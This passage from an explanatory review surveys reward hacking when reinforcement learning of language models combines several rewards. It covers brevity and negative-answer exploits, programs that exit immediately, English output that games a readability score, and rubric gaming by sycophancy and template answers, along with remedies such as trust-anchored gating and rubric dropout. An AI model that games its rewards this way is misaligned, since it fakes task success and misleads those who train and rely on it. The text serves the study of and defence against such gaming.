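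The theorem describes where training ends up, but getting there may take a very long time. In one calculation with the numbers above, the worked solution became more likely at first, and the guess reached 99 percent probability after about 10,000 updates. With η at 0.8, ρ at 0.5 and a different starting point, this took a million updates. The analysis also keeps ρ fixed, whereas a real model can get better at mathematics during training.

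### Results with brevity and negative answers

The main experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the added reward was 1 for any answer shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it was 1 if the final answer was a negative number, which imitates a flaw in a grading program. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative correct answer, so on the other 95 percent no response can earn both this reward and the reward for correctness.

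The table shows pass@4, the share of about 1,500 new problems on which at least one of four attempts was right.

| Training reward | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
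| Minimum | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 0.222 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

When the equal-weight sum included the brevity reward, both models' answers shrank to an average of 9 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model answered only 1. The correct answer is 4, which the model trained on correctness alone worked out in 205 tokens.

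The larger model's score rose from 0.076 before training to 0.220, but this may not be a real improvement. The experiment cut answers off at 512 tokens, and the untrained model's answers averaged 497. Many of them were probably cut off before they finished, while a guess is short enough to fit within the limit.

The negative-answer reward did more damage. Under the equal-weight sum, nearly every answer from both models was negative, and pass@4 fell below its starting level. Programming gave similar results when the added reward favored programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, faster than any correct program could. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that exit immediately, and its pass@4 was 0.108, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone.

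Size did not prevent the collapse. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the negative-answer reward kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4 percent accuracy on single attempts, compared with 70.8 percent for correctness alone. The brevity reward was less destructive in some models. With a more generous length limit, the same large model still reached 57.9 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also kept much of its accuracy because it learned to reason within the limit.

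### Why conflict did not protect the sum

On 95 percent of the problems, an answer cannot be both correct and negative, so the two criteria conflict completely. Yet the negative-answer setting had some of the worst results in the table. If conflict alone made a combined score hard to exploit, this setting should have been the safest.

Conflicting criteria block an exploit only when the exploit loses more than it gains. Copying the user's message loses a lot under a score that includes novelty, because an ordinary reply earns novelty almost every time. Giving up on a hard problem loses much less. With η at 0 and equal weights, the negative answer always earns 0.5, while the honest attempt earns 0.5 × ρ. If the model solves the problem 30 percent of the time, switching to the negative answer gains 0.5 and loses only 0.15.

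When the rewards conflict, the policy can thus satisfy only one of them, and training favours the one it can earn more reliably. A compromise might have helped, as giving partial information did for requests that were risky to answer in full, but none was available because an answer cannot be half negative and half correct.

This part of the argument also applies to conversation, because the calculation depends only on how often each kind of response earns each reward. A model can add a question mark or a cheerful phrase more reliably than it can give useful advice. A developer who adds a reward for these features to a score for good advice could therefore make exploitation more likely, even if the two often conflict. It is less certain that the collapse would be as severe, because conversation scores usually give partial credit for mediocre advice, whereas a wrong answer in mathematics earns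 nothing.

### Weights, minimums and multipliers

Giving the easy reward a smaller weight does not reliably prevent exploitation. Going by the averages, it should work as long as the ratio of the added weight to the main weight is below ρ, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should be safe on any problem where ρ is above about 0.11. These weights protected the larger model against the negative-answer reward (pass@4 of 0.616) but not the smaller model (0.040), and they protected neither model against the brevity reward.

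GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains part of this. Suppose none of the eight answers to a hard problem is right and one of them is short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answer has an advantage of 2.65, the same as with a weight of 1. The smaller weight matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. When Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, a lower weight delayed the takeover by negative answers but never prevented it.

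The theorem does not cover the minimum of the two rewards, because the minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer. However, it also gives none for a long correct answer. In the model above, the guess and the worked solution both receive 0.1, so training does not favor the solution. In the negative-answer setting, the minimum can reward a correct answer on only 5 percent of the problems. The smaller model learned something, reaching 0.387, while the larger one collapsed.

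The Lagrangian version adapts the moving multipliers of Moskovitz and colleagues. It raised the added reward's weight when fewer than half of all answers earned that reward, and lowered it when more than half did. Once the share passed one half, the weight fell to zero within about 20 updates and training continued on correctness alone, yet the policy did not recover. It may have had little to learn from by then, because identical wrong answers in a group receive identical rewards, so their advantages are zero. This is a weak test of multipliers in general. A sensible developer would not require half of all answers to be negative when 5 percent of the correct ones are, and this version lacked the original's pull towards the starting model.

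Adding a KL penalty did not fix the summed reward either. In the brevity setting, the larger model was right on 20.7 percent of single attempts without a penalty and 20.3 percent with the penalty weight β at 0.01. With β at 1, the model hardly changed from its starting state, and its accuracy was 5.4 percent. The researchers did not test values between 0.01 and 1.

### Trust-anchored gating

The rule that worked treats the rewards unequally. Li and colleagues call it trust-anchored gating. One reward serves as the anchor, and the others count only if a response earns it:

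reward = anchor × (1 + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Each R is an added reward, and each λ sets how much it counts. With correctness as the anchor and a single λ of 1, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1. In the worked example, the solution still scores 0.505, but the guess drops from 0.55 to 0.1. Training then settles on the worked solution from any starting point if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1, by a second theorem.

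In the brevity setting, the gate kept the larger model's pass@4 at 0.581 and made its answers 44 percent shorter than correctness-only training did. The result was not sensitive to λ. On the smaller model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave single-attempt accuracies between 25.4 and 28.2 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for correctness-only training.

The gate gives short and long wrong answers the same reward, so it does not discourage short ones. Short wrong answers made up 39 percent of the smaller model's responses after gated training with λ set to 1, compared with about 7 percent after training on correctness alone. This probably matters little in a mathematics test, but a person asking for advice might prefer a careful wrong answer, which they could check, to a bare one.

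Other researchers had used such gates before. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens. They also found that the model optimized the easier reward first, and that lowering its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO. With the ungated sum, accuracy had fallen about 5 points from its starting value of 55.4 percent, far from a collapse. Most problems can be properly solved within 4,000 tokens, so the two rewards were much more compatible than in the experiments with a 200-token limit.

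#### Choosing the anchor

In mathematics the anchor is obvious. For cases where it isn't, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 updates. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, using the KL distance per token on text that the copy writes. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor. The idea is that exploits tend to be responses the starting model would almost never give, so a copy that has learned one will have moved far from it.

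The test selected correctness every time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the copy trained on brevity moved 4.2 times as far as the one trained on correctness, and the copy trained on negative answers moved 2.8 times as far. In programming, the ratios were between 12 and 21.

The test could easily fail in conversation. A copy that has switched entirely to one kind of response has a KL distance of −ln(p), where p is that response's original probability. The distance is 6.9 for a response the starting model gave once in 1,000 times and 0.7 for one it gave half the time. Many models already tend to agree with the user before any reward training, so a reward for user approval might move the model less than a reward for accuracy, and the test would make approval the anchor.

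Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what people want. They also assume that at least one reward has no exploit of the unlikely kind, and that a single reward deserves priority. The second assumption doesn't clearly hold for an assistant that has to be both helpful and harmless. Their theorems cover only two all-or-nothing rewards, although the gate also worked in an experiment with three.

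Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a related rule on chat data in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They multiplied a reward model's score by a second model's estimate of the probability that the reply was genuine, which reduced sycophancy more than averaging several reward models did.

### Normalising each reward separately

A year earlier, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had offered a different explanation. In *MO-GRPO*, they argued that GRPO neglects rewards that vary little from one answer to the next. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage calculated from their sum correlates at 0.98 with the more variable reward and at only 0.20 with the other. MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages, which brings both correlations to 0.71.

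The MO-GRPO paper tests the method on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model learned to score well on readability by writing simple English with no Japanese in it. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent under MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 68.7 percent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 percent for MO-GRPO. A simple penalty for output in the wrong language also worked, reducing the share under GRPO to 1.2 percent.

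Ichihara and colleagues concluded that their method, MO-GRPO, consistently avoids reward hacking. But in experiments by Li and colleagues, it collapsed, as the ordinary sum of rewards did. The larger model's pass@4 under MO-GRPO was 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward.

The two results are consistent because separate normalisation corrects a mismatch in scale. In a further translation experiment, Ichihara and colleagues rescaled the rewards once, before training, and this also prevented the exploit. Correctness and brevity are both scored 0 or 1, so they have no such mismatch, and giving them equal influence doesn't change the fact that one is easier to earn. But the theorem on symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, and Li and colleagues calculate that MO-GRPO can do better than the ordinary sum when the rewards are more compatible. With ρ at 0.9 and groups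 of eight, MO-GRPO always ends with the guess if η is below about 0.18. Above that, it can keep the worked solution if the policy starts close enough to that solution.

On general requests, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised the reward model's score while the length score fell. MO-GRPO left both scores roughly unchanged. The researchers consider this the right outcome for opposing rewards, but it also means the model gained almost nothing from training.

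### Rubrics with many criteria

For open-ended questions, developers now often combine far more than two criteria. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as mentioning a drug's side effects or organising the answer clearly. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

weight of the criteria met / total weight

Rubrics of this kind can mix specific criteria that are hard to meet with generic ones that are easy. Researchers have seen exploits such as sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

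In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to a separate set of questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This resembles learning the easy reward, since a single template can satisfy a criterion such as clear organisation on every prompt.

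Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every update, so that no criterion counts toward the reward every time. Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science. Each figure comes from a single run, so the medical gain could be due to chance. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers led to a medical score of 27.0 percent, slightly worse than with no remedy.

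The remedy seems to work only with a long rubric. Li and colleagues tried it with two rewards, dropping the added one in half of the groups, and three of their four combinations of model and reward still collapsed. Guessing remained a reliable way to earn the brevity reward, even though that reward was available only half the time.

Rubrics can also contain gates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, however many additional criteria it meets. Models trained this way to answer questions about images averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. The method also changed several other things, including how a program checks each criterion, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

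A more accurate judge removes some of the exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the criteria that a 7-billion-parameter model had newly learned to satisfy. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

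But even with the more accurate judge, the rubric itself misdirected training. Strong models grading with the rubric rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's, while strong models grading without a rubric rated them lower. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether an answer contains something, and every criterion had a positive weight, so adding material was usually the easiest way to raise the score.
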